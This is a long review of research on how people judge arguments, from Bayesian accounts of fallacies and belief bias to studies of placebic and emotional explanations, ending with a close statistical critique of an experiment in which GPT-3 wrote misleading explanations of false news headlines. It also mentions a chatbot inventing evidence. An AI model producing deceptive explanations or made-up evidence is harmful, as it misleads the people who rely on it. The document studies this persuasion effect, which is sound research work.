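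An implausible conclusion can be evidence about the person or system that argues for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is always right and a 50% chance that it answers "true" or "false" at random. The chatbot then says that a claim is true, although the reader had thought it only 5% likely. The reader should now think there is about a 9% chance that the chatbot is always right, because a chatbot answering at random would call such a claim true 50% of the time, and one that is always right would do so only 5% of the time. If the reader had thought the claim 95% likely, the chance that the chatbot is always right should have risen to about 66%.

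The chatbot's answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both cases, because that figure already allows for the chance that the chatbot is guessing. The reader shouldn't discount this answer again for being implausible, but should discount the next one, since after the implausible claim the chatbot's answer to an unrelated question has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

### Fallacies that are sometimes good arguments

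Textbooks usually define a fallacy by its form. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) looked at three fallacies: the argument from ignorance (nobody has shown that it's false, so it's true), the circular argument and the slippery slope. They found that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so the fault in the textbook examples seems to lie in their content rather than their form.

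One example is the argument "nobody has found a dangerous side effect, so the drug is safe". Suppose a safe drug always passes its trial. If a large trial would miss a real danger only 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 50. If the trial had ten patients and would miss the danger 95% of the time, the ratio is barely above 1. The argument is worded the same way in both cases, so readers can't tell whether it is strong without knowing about the trial.

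GPT-3 gave a reason of this kind for rejecting the headline about rats besieging a New York restaurant, saying that no reliable outlet had reported the story. The strength of that reason depends on how likely reliable outlets would be to cover the story if it were true. They might well not report rats at a restaurant, but they would almost certainly report a Nobel Prize for Anthony Fauci, so a lack of coverage would be close to proof that the Fauci headline was false. The strength of a slippery slope argument also depends on facts, in this case how likely each step is. If there are three steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the bad outcome has a 73% chance, but at 30% per step it has less than a 3% chance.

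The snow argument is a textbook fallacy of the kind that can make a conclusion seem more believable by resembling a valid argument. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* attributes this effect to matching words, but also considers the possibility that people respond to the strength of the arguments. Cold air is some evidence of snow, so people who find the snowy conclusion more believable may be reasoning sensibly.

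Circular arguments have the opposite problem. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* classes them as valid but inductively weak, and notes that their validity makes them hard to recognise as fallacies. GPT-3's explanation of the Florida House headline was circular.

### What an invalid step suggests about the answer

The same arithmetic applies when the evidence is a flaw in the reasoning. In an invented example, an AI system gives 1,000 answers, and 10% of them are false. Its reasoning is invalid for half of the false answers and a tenth of the true ones.

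| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| True answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

If a reader spots an invalid step, the answer is one of the 140, of which 50 are false. The chance that the answer is false rises from 10% to about 36%, which is a good reason to check it, though it is still probably true. Valid reasoning is less informative because it lowers the chance of a false answer only from 10% to about 6%.

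In the table's imaginary system, an answer's plausibility is also evidence about whether the reasoning is valid. Overall, 14% of the explanations are invalid, but a reader who knows from another source that an answer is false should put the chance of invalid reasoning at 50%.

The size of the effect depends on how well the reader judges arguments. Suppose a reader objects to 70% of the invalid explanations but also, wrongly, to 20% of the valid ones. The reader will object to the explanations for 45 false answers and 225 true ones, so the chance that an answer is false rises only to 17% when the reader objects. The effect also depends on the AI. If invalid reasoning were equally common with true and false answers, spotting it would give the reader no information about the answer, however skilled the reader was.

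### Objections to the Bayesian account

The examples above supplied the numbers needed to calculate likelihood ratios, but ordinary arguments don't. A reader has to estimate how often outlets would report a rat infestation, and two sensible readers may disagree. A theorist can also choose a ratio after seeing a judgement, and so make almost any judgement look rational. The account explains what makes an argument from ignorance strong or weak, but it gives little practical help to readers who don't know the subject.

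Coherence is also a low standard. A person can start with an absurd prior, update it perfectly and still believe something absurd. In defence of the approach, *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework* cites work linking Bayesian reasoning to the goal of keeping beliefs as accurate as possible. It calls Bayesian argumentation arguably the state of the art in measuring argument quality, but concedes that the field has neglected some key features of argumentation.

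Some theorists think fallacies are wrong for a different reason. Corner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, distinguishes theories about the truth of claims, which include the Bayesian one, from procedural theories, which set out the rights and duties of people in a debate. Someone who makes an accusation and then says "you can't prove it's false" shifts the burden of proof, which could break the rules of a procedural theory even if the lack of a disproof is evidence for the accusation. Such rules matter more in a dispute between two people than to a reader who only wants to know whether a headline is true.

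The psychologist Lance Rips objects to the attempt to turn deduction into a matter of probability, which he has called "imperialistic", according to *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*. He had already tested whether people who judge validity and people who judge strength put arguments in the same order, as they should if a valid argument is just an argument of maximum strength.

### "Does it follow?" and "is it strong?"

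In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), Rips had people judge the same arguments for either deductive correctness or inductive strength. One valid argument had the odd premise that Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, and the conclusion that she rolls in the mud. An invalid argument had the premise that she rolls in the mud, and the plausible conclusion that she rolls in the mud and gets dirty. People judging correctness preferred arguments of the first type, and people judging strength preferred the second. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

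But the people who judged strength weren't following probability theory either. If Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, she certainly rolls in the mud, so no argument can be stronger. They may have been judging whether the story was believable. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, suggested that they were drawing on their knowledge that mud makes people dirty. To prevent this, Heit and Rotello replaced the events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D".

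Two groups of 40 students judged four valid and four invalid arguments, assuming that the premises were true. One group said whether the conclusion was then necessarily true, and the other whether it was plausible. A second experiment, with 48 people in each group, used arguments about categories, such as "all birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C" and the reverse inference from robins to birds.

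Sensitivity, measured by d′ as in the previous section, was about twice as high in the groups that judged necessity. If people had simply demanded more strength before calling an argument valid, the two kinds of group would have been equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The table also includes a later experiment from *How many kinds of reasoning?* (Lassiter and Goodman, 2012).

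| Experiment and question | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heit and Rotello, letters: necessary? | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| Heit and Rotello, letters: plausible? | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Heit and Rotello, categories: necessary? | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Heit and Rotello, categories: plausible? | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Lassiter and Goodman: necessary? | 82% | 41% | 1.15 |
| Lassiter and Goodman: plausible? | 94% | 82% | 0.63 |

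The lower d′ doesn't mean that the "plausible" groups reasoned badly. Someone who learns that all robins have some property can reasonably find it plausible that all birds have it, and that answer counts as a false alarm only because the argument is invalid. The individual scores are also crude because, as *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* points out, people who judge only four arguments of each kind have very coarse hit and false-alarm rates.

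Lassiter and Goodman thought the difference came from the meaning of the words "necessary" and "plausible". In their model, people estimate one quantity, the probability of the conclusion given the premises, and then raise it to a power that depends on the word in the question. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the power, so the word hardly affects valid arguments, but it can greatly affect arguments with middling probabilities. To test this, they put the word into the conclusion itself ("so, it is plausible that horses have enzyme X") and analysed answers from 485 people. With the powers they estimated, and leaving out random answers, if half of people accept an argument with no such word, 38% would accept it with "necessary" and 85% with "plausible". Changing that word alone changed d′, as the table shows. They did not find Rips's reversal, and they report that Heit and Rotello didn't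 either.

Researchers still disagree about whether the two kinds of judgement use different processes. In *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, Heit (2015) reviewed four imaging studies that found somewhat different brain activity for deduction and induction, and thought they made a good case for two processes. He also warned that such differences can arise when people say "yes" more often in one task than the other, as they usually do in the table.

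Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, varied both validity and believability in three experiments. Validity had more effect on judgements of necessity, and believability had more effect on judgements of plausibility. Even so, a single underlying dimension was enough to explain how the two kinds of judgement changed together across conditions. This weakens the case for two processes, but not the finding that people answer the two questions differently, which is what matters for interpreting a study of AI explanations.

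### When using prior belief is an error

Even "is it strong?" can mean either "how much does the reason support the conclusion?" or "how plausible is the conclusion, given the reason?" The likelihood ratio answers the first question and the posterior probability answers the second, so prior belief should affect only the second answer. For the listener who started at 5%, the cold air was fairly strong evidence of snow, but it didn't make snow likely.

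| Question | Proper use of the conclusion's plausibility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| If the premises are true, does the conclusion follow? | As a prompt to look again for a counterexample | Answering from belief |
| If the premises are true, is the conclusion plausible? | As part of the answer, unless the argument is valid | Calling a valid argument weak because its conclusion is hard to believe |
| How much does the reason support the conclusion? | None, though it may affect trust in the source's next claim | Marking the reason up or down |
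| Are the premises true? | As a reason to doubt them, if the argument is valid | Giving them a higher probability than the conclusion |
| Is the conclusion true? | As the starting point | Ignoring it, or counting it twice |

The participants in the 1983 experiments were answering the question in the first row, so it was an error to accept an invalid argument because they agreed with its conclusion. Someone who reads an AI explanation and then rates how true a headline is should use what they already believe, because they are answering the question in the last row.

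The first row is less clear for people who cannot follow an argument and have to guess. Guessing from the conclusion could not have helped them in the 1983 experiments. With the imaginary AI system above, a reader who guessed that the explanations of implausible answers were the invalid ones would do better than chance without judging the logic.

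## Whether valid arguments persuade people more than fallacious ones

People can accept that an argument is valid and remain unpersuaded because they doubt a premise. They can also spot a fallacy in an argument and still come to believe the conclusion. The experiments on syllogisms measured how people judged arguments, but not whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Persuasion researchers do measure this, but the arguments they call "strong" need not be valid.

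### How persuasion researchers choose strong arguments

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, one of the best-known theories of persuasion, in the late 1970s and the 1980s. By "elaboration" they mean thinking about what a message says. According to the model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments. Others rely more on cues that take little effort to use, such as the author's expertise. A confident tone in an AI system's reasoning trace could be such a cue.

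In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might make all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students heard that this could happen the following year, others that it would take ten years. One message in favour of the exam used statistics, such as evidence that test scores had recovered at universities with such exams. Another used opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the message's author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers also varied whether the message supposedly came from a national education commission or a high-school class.

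The quality of the arguments had a large effect on students who might have to take the exam, while the source had little effect on them. The source mattered more to students who would graduate too early to take it. Someone who glances at a chatbot's reasons for an answer they don't much care about is in a similar position to the second group.

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by having other students rate a large set for persuasiveness, then picking some with high ratings and some with low ones. They defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it. This suits their purpose, because they can tell who is reading carefully by using a message whose flaws only careful readers notice. But it makes the claim that strong arguments persuade attentive people almost true by definition. The same arguments had much less effect on people with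 no stake in the exam, which is a more informative result.

Ratings of this kind don't measure validity. The recovery in test scores doesn't entail that the university should introduce the exam, since scores might have recovered anyway, or the exam might cost more than it is worth. The argument "every university should require this exam, so ours should" is valid, but most students would probably find it weak, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise. In *The Role of Argument Quality in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (1988), Areni and Lutz objected that strong and weak messages in this research often differed in how desirable the promised consequences were, as well as in how well the evidence supported them, so a student who agrees with the "strong" message may simply like the idea of higher scores.

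The research therefore shows that attentive people respond to something in an argument's content, but it can't show whether they respond to the logic.

### Separating logic from opinion

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the Argument Evaluation Test in *Reasoning Independently of Prior Belief and Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (1997). The test measures how well people judge arguments regardless of whether they agree with them. Each item is a short dispute between a fictional person called Dale and a critic. In one, Dale wants to cut welfare because recipients spend their food stamps on expensive food. The critic replies that 95% of recipients use them for bare essentials, and Dale answers that many people on welfare are lazy. Test-takers assume that the factual claims are correct and rate the strength of Dale's answer.

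That answer is weak whether or not welfare should be cut, because it doesn't address the critic's point about how people use food stamps. A reader who wants to cut welfare may still be tempted to give it a good mark.

People also say how much they agree with each of Dale's opinions. A regression for each person then estimates how closely their ratings follow those of a group of experts, after adjusting for the person's own opinions. A person scores high if they give good ratings to the answers the experts rated well, including answers that support opinions the person rejects. Stanovich and West found that scores were higher among people with greater cognitive ability and among those more willing to consider evidence against their beliefs. This willingness predicted scores even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

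The test is closer to everyday argument than syllogisms are, but the experts also rated strength rather than validity. Political psychologists have gone back to syllogisms to get arguments with a definite right answer.

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 16 political arguments to 924 visitors to a psychology website. Half of the arguments were valid, which the researchers call "sound", and half had conclusions that liberals tend to favour. One valid argument was that marijuana should be illegal because it is a dangerous drug and all dangerous drugs should be illegal. Participants had to assume the premises were true and say whether the conclusion followed.

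They were right 73% of the time, and the odds that they accepted an argument were about 8.6 times as high when it was valid. Their politics also mattered. The table shows the average change in the percentage of arguments they accepted for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale.

| Conclusion | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −6 points | −2 points |
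| Conservative | +1 point | +6 points |

Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, each step toward conservatism lowered acceptance of liberal conclusions by about 4 points and raised acceptance of conservative ones by the same amount. Two people four steps apart would therefore differ by roughly 16 points on each kind of conclusion. Politics had about the same effect on the odds of accepting a valid argument as on the odds of accepting an invalid one, which is expected if political agreement changes people's response bias and not their sensitivity to logic.

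The second study used everyday wording. The 1,489 participants, from another research website, first had a short training session with feedback on four easy arguments. They then read four political ones. One ran roughly like this:

- Judge Wilson thinks it is acceptable to end a living thing's life if it is not a person.
- In her view, fetuses are persons.
- So she concludes that nobody may end a fetus's life.

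This argument is invalid, because the first belief doesn't cover what one may do to a person. But people often say "if" in conversation when they mean "if and only if", and the conclusion does follow when the first belief is read that way.

Accuracy was only 53%, compared with 50% by chance. Participants rated each argument from −3 (certainly unsound) to 3 (certainly sound), and validity raised ratings by 0.66 points. The topic had a larger effect, with arguments about capital punishment scoring 0.99 points lower than those about affirmative action. For each step more conservative a participant was, ratings rose by 0.06 points for conservative conclusions and fell by 0.07 for liberal ones.

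The third study used the same arguments with a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives, leaving out moderates. Accuracy was 56%, validity raised ratings by 0.55 points, and the effect of political agreement was about half as large as in the second study. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on arguments with no political content.

Validity had a clear effect in all three studies, but people were much worse at recognising it when arguments used everyday wording. The samples and tasks also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole drop from 73%. AI explanations are usually closer to the everyday arguments than to the others.

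*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 2020 study by Calvillo and colleagues, in which both liberals and conservatives were more likely to accept a syllogism's conclusion if it matched their politics. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection judged the syllogisms more accurately overall, but their politics influenced them just as much. Aspernäs and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a representative Swedish sample, on topics such as climate change.

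One possible explanation is that participants know the right answer but prefer to support their own side. To test this, Keller and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers in three of their four studies, which covered American politics and German environmentalism. The bonuses didn't reduce the bias, so people probably believed their answers, unless the payments were too small to matter. Some participants barely seemed to judge the logic. The researchers excluded 37 of the 178 people who finished the first study because they had marked all 24 conclusions as correct, including the invalid ones.

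Participants in these political studies judged only whether conclusions followed from the premises. Unlike the readers in the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, they didn't report whether the arguments had changed their beliefs.

### Reasons with no content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a well-known field experiment that measured what people did after hearing a reason. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first, giving either no reason, "because I have to make copies", or "because I'm in a rush". The researchers called the copying reason "placebic", by analogy with a placebo, because everyone who wants to use a photocopier has to make copies, so the reason tells the listener nothing new.

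The empty reason should have worked no better than no reason at all if people listened to the content, but as well as the real one if they habitually granted favours whenever somebody gave a reason. The researchers expected people to follow this habit only when the favour was small, meaning that the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
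|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The percentages match the prediction, but the groups were tiny. The evidence that empty reasons work depends on 14 people agreeing when given one, compared with 9 who agreed without a reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman puts that difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14 in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points to 60. The claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is even less certain, because the estimated difference between the two effects is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

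Popular accounts often leave out the large favours. Gelman criticises a recent business book that uses the experiment to argue that the word "because" is persuasive whatever comes after it. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The difference between the empty reason and no reason was only slightly larger than its standard error.

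Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier request in three studies, with 82, 42 and 96 people. She compared reasons the speaker could control, such as not wanting to wait, with reasons the speaker couldn't, such as feeling sick. Fewer people agreed when the reason was controllable. In the second and third studies, people given a controllable reason also agreed less often than people given the requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither study replicated the original result. Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear.

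Her studies were only a partial replication, because the conditions and wording differed. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is compatible with almost any result unless one can predict when they will be mindful. The combined evidence suggests that an empty reason may help with a small favour, but it doesn't support the idea that people generally ignore the content of reasons.

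Even the original result can be explained without assuming mindlessness. People who give a reason, even a poor one, show that they know they are asking for something, and a listener might reward that politeness. A chatbot's user isn't doing the chatbot a favour, so this explanation would not apply to AI.

### Empty explanations in software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in an app. Thirty people with a background in information technology used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".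 The third saw real ones, which described how the app supposedly calculated calories and other nutritional values, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
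| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The trust ratings differ so much that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with ten people per group. The lunch choices are less convincing, because a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about 9% of the time even if the empty explanations made no difference. Eiband and colleagues did no significance tests because the groups were so small.

The "empty" explanations also contained some information. One said that users would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the claim that the recommended meal gives the best result is new information, and the group without explanations didn't see it. The four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been following the claim rather than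 the reason. Separating the two would have required a fourth group that saw the claim without a reason.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This is a good suggestion but doesn't go quite far enough, because an explanation can increase trust through its content, through its mere presence, or by repeating the recommendation more forcefully.

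### Fallacies in emotional language

Researchers can use language models to change the style of many arguments while trying to keep the logic the same. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies, and used four language models to produce 800 emotional versions. One original, an appeal to popularity, argued that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine ferrets darting joyfully around the room. The models also added personal stories or replaced neutral words with loaded ones.

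Three people, all native English speakers with some higher education, read each argument. They named the fallacy or chose "none", gave the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the majority's choice of fallacy with F1. For each fallacy, F1 combines the share of the readers' labels that were correct with the share of actual cases that they found. A perfect score is 1.

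| Version | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Added imagery | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Added story | 0.468 | 0.096 |

On average, emotional rewriting lowered F1 by about 14.5% of its original value but raised convincingness by only 0.04 standard deviations. When the rewriting used loaded words, readers were worse at naming the fallacy but found the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. People can therefore fail to say what is wrong with an argument without being persuaded by it.

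The small effect on convincingness may partly reflect the choice of arguments. They were the kind that websites use to teach people to recognise fallacies, and 59% of readers' ratings were the lowest possible. Arguments that hardly anyone finds convincing are a poor test of whether emotional language can make fallacies persuasive.

The drop in detection, from about 91% of the originals to 86% of the rewritten versions, is also hard to interpret because the study included no good arguments. Without a false alarm rate, we can't tell whether readers became worse at distinguishing fallacious arguments from good ones or only less willing to call an argument fallacious. The lower F1 scores show that readers also confused the fallacies with one another more often.

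Some of those apparent mistakes might not have been the readers' fault, because a reader who correctly named the fallacy in a rewritten argument would have been marked wrong if the original contained a different one. In an earlier check, the models kept the original fallacy in only 89% of rewritten arguments. Chen and colleagues then dropped the method that most often changed the reasoning and used only the best model from each of four families, so the share was probably higher in the final set.

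Readers rated arguments about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than average when they saw no fallacy in them. Spotting a fallacy may make people less likely to accept an argument, but it could equally be that people who like an argument don't look for a fallacy, as research on belief bias would suggest. The results for emotions don't show cause and effect either. People who reported fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies, with F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.34 against 0.44 for people who felt nothing in particular, but the researchers didn't assign these feelings at random. They could not have done so with the model's rewritten texts, because readers often didn't feel the intended emotion.

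### Opinions about AI

Readers may also judge an argument by what they think of its author. They can reasonably give less weight to an unreliable source's factual claims, but whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on the source.

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese university students to rate the logic of two passages on the same topic, without saying who had written them. A Baidu chatbot wrote the first, which was clearly organised but contained made-up evidence. A student wrote the second, which was livelier but less carefully argued. About nine in ten participants guessed correctly which was which, so most participants' opinions of AI could have affected their ratings.

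In the first part, 80 of the 129 students had a half-hour lecture on logical argument before reading. They gave the AI text an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the human text 3.78. The other 49 rated the AI text almost the same, at 3.56, but the human text higher, at 4.20. The lecture may have made students more critical of fluent human writing. However, the students who heard it were undergraduates in writing classes and the others were taking master's courses, so the groups might have differed even without the lecture.

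The second part used answers from 204 students to test whether their opinions about AI predicted which text they preferred. Their opinion of AI's logical ability was the strongest of the five predictors tested, ahead of opinions about its efficiency, style and creativity. Cun and colleagues conclude that people overrate AI's arguments if they think it reasons well and underrate them if they think it reasons badly.

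The evidence for this is weak. Students appear to have answered the questions about AI after reading and rating the texts, so liking the AI text may have improved their opinion of AI. There was only one pair of texts, and the AI text came first. The paper also has errors that make it hard to rely on. One table, as labelled, shows that students who preferred the AI text had a lower opinion of AI's logic, which contradicts the conclusion. The columns are probably swapped. The ethics statement refers to approval from two British universities and to a "writer study" that the paper doesn't describe.

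A better test would give everyone the same text and tell a random half that an AI had written it. Even then, an opinion about the author would be only one influence on the rating. In the first part of the study, some students preferred the AI text because it cited research, which the chatbot had invented.

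## Valid and invalid AI explanations of true and false news

Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines is probably the most direct test so far of whether the logic of an AI explanation affects what people believe. It included valid and invalid explanations of right and wrong verdicts.

The researchers recruited American citizens through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated 20 statements. In total, 589 people rated news headlines, giving 11,780 trials, and 610 rated trivia. In the headline group, 300 people saw a verdict with a reason and 289 saw only the verdict, such as "This is false". Everyone received right and wrong verdicts in about equal numbers, and learned only at the end that some had been deceptive.

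The verdict-only group, which the diet-app experiment lacked, shows how much the explanations added to the verdicts.

### How the researchers chose the explanations

The researchers gave GPT-3 twelve examples based on articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. It then wrote five honest and five misleading explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked these higher if they were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers checked the facts and logic of the highest-ranked explanations, then randomly removed some to get similar numbers of valid and invalid ones. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one misleading explanation. The honest and misleading explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

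One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. Participants rated the headline from 1 to 5, read an explanation, and could then change their rating. The misleading explanation called the headline true because Planned Parenthood had announced a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". The researchers coded this explanation as invalid because the premise could be true and the headline still false, since the tour has a different name and no date. The honest explanation said that Planned Parenthood hadn't said anything about an "Abort-a-Palooza". The researchers coded it as valid because an organisation can't announce an event without mentioning it.

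The list of explanations in the 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues gives these totals:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, false headline | 6 | 5 |
| Right verdict, true headline | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong verdict, false headline | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong verdict, true headline | 10 | 7 |

Half of the 56 explanations are valid, but only four of the misleading explanations of false headlines are, and the study's main finding about logic depends on those four.

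### What explanations added to the verdict

Danry and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients, which are adjustments to a baseline. The baseline is the average final rating of a false headline that the AI correctly called false without explaining why, which was 1.68. A wrong verdict adds 0.71, giving 2.39. Adding an explanation takes off 0.07, but an explanation of a wrong verdict adds a further 0.32, giving 2.64. Doing the same sums for every condition produces these averages:

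| | Right verdict only | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict only | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Compared with a wrong verdict alone, a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.25. The paper reports larger coefficients, 0.32 (p = 0.009) and −0.72 (p = 0.0001), because they are differences between effects. For false headlines, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict changed belief by +0.25 and adding one to a right verdict changed it by −0.07, a difference of 0.32. The same difference for true headlines is −0.40, and −0.72 is −0.40 minus 0.32.

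The AI's verdict affected belief more than its explanation did. When the AI gave no explanation, changing its verdict from right to wrong raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01.

Adding a misleading explanation to a wrong verdict made no significant difference to belief in trivia statements. Average belief in false ones rose from 2.29 to 3.48 with the wrong verdict alone, and to 3.47 with an explanation as well. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia, so they don't need an explanation to be convinced. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Many may have had no opinion about, for example, how many points a K scores in Scrabble, and accepted the AI's answer.

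### Are misleading explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

The title of the published paper says that misleading explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. This claim is based on the size of the change in each rating, in either direction. For false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a misleading one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94. The researchers did not preregister this comparison.

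The paper reports differences of 0.29 and 0.40 between honest and misleading explanations, but labels them inconsistently. The text gives 0.29 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones, while the table labels the two columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items". The text is almost certainly right, because the columns contain 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, which add up to the 6,000 that 300 people gave by rating 20 headlines each. The smaller column also holds 39% of the ratings, which matches the 39% of the 28 headlines that were false.

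People may have changed their ratings less after honest explanations because they had less room to change them. The regression tables leave out the ratings before feedback, but we can estimate them. Honest explanations of false headlines changed ratings by 0.39 on average and left them at 1.61, so the average beforehand was at most 2.00. Misleading explanations changed ratings by 0.68 on average and left them at 2.64, so the average beforehand was at least 1.96. If the two groups of ratings were similar before feedback, as random assignment should ensure, both must have averaged about 2.0. The same reasoning gives an average of between 3.2 and 3.3 for true headlines.

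These ranges would be wider if many people had moved away from the AI's verdict, so measuring change in either direction seems to have made little difference here, though it could have been a serious flaw.

A reader who starts at 2.0 can move down by only 1 point but up by 3. Honest explanations of false headlines moved readers about 40% of the available distance, and misleading ones just over 20%. For true headlines, honest explanations moved readers about 30% of the available distance and misleading ones about 40%. On this measure, misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones only for true headlines. Neither this percentage nor the raw change is clearly a better measure of persuasion.

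The extra change also doesn't seem specific to explanations. By the same estimates of prior belief, a wrong verdict without an explanation moved belief in true headlines about twice as far as a right one. Danry and colleagues suggest that misleading explanations change belief more because they are novel or emotional, as fake news often is. A simpler possibility is that people revise a rating more when the feedback contradicts it, and wrong verdicts contradicted people's ratings more often.

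### The effect of logical validity

When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was logically invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). When the AI correctly called a false headline false, invalidity had no significant effect on belief (β = 0.12). It also had no significant effect when the AI wrongly called a false trivia item true (β = −0.13).

After misleading explanations of false headlines, the average belief rating was 2.58 if the explanation was valid and 2.35 if it was invalid, so invalidity lowered belief by 0.23. After honest explanations, the averages were 1.66 and 1.78, so invalidity raised belief by 0.12. The −0.35 is the difference between these two effects (−0.23 − 0.12). In both cases, invalid explanations moved people less towards the AI's verdict than valid ones did.

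Belief in false headlines was 2.39 after a wrong verdict with no explanation, almost the same as the 2.35 after one with an invalid explanation. Invalid explanations therefore seem to have added nothing to the verdict's effect, as one would expect if people pay attention to an explanation's content. But the wrong verdict alone raised belief from about 2.0 to 2.39, so Danry and colleagues overstate their case when they write that convincing people of something false requires a logical explanation.

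They also conclude that validity matters for false headlines but not for true ones. The averages for misleading explanations of true headlines are nearly the same, at 2.48 for valid explanations and 2.46 for invalid ones. But one result can be significant and the other not even if the underlying effect is the same. The regression tests directly whether the effect of validity differs between true and false headlines, and the difference was not significant (0.31, p = 0.13). The trivia result is also inconclusive, since its standard error of 0.19 makes it compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as −0.35.

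The p-value of 0.02 may also be too low. The researchers rightly accounted for the relation between ratings of the same headline, but the usual correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are few groups. The groups here are the 28 headlines, 11 of which were false.

### A possible error in the validity analysis

According to the paper, the analysis of validity included only trials with explanations. There were 6,000 of these, but the table for the analysis lists 11,780 observations, the total for both groups.

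The averages suggest the same problem. If the analysis had used only trials with explanations, the average for all explanations in each row below would lie between the averages for valid and invalid ones. In every row it falls outside that range, by too much to be a rounding error. The last column shows what the "valid" average would be if the researchers had accidentally counted every trial without an explanation as valid.

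| | "Valid" | Invalid | All explanations | "Valid" if it includes verdict-only trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, false headline | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Right verdict, true headline | 3.70 | 3.72 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Wrong verdict, false headline | 2.58 | 2.35 | 2.64 | 2.60 |
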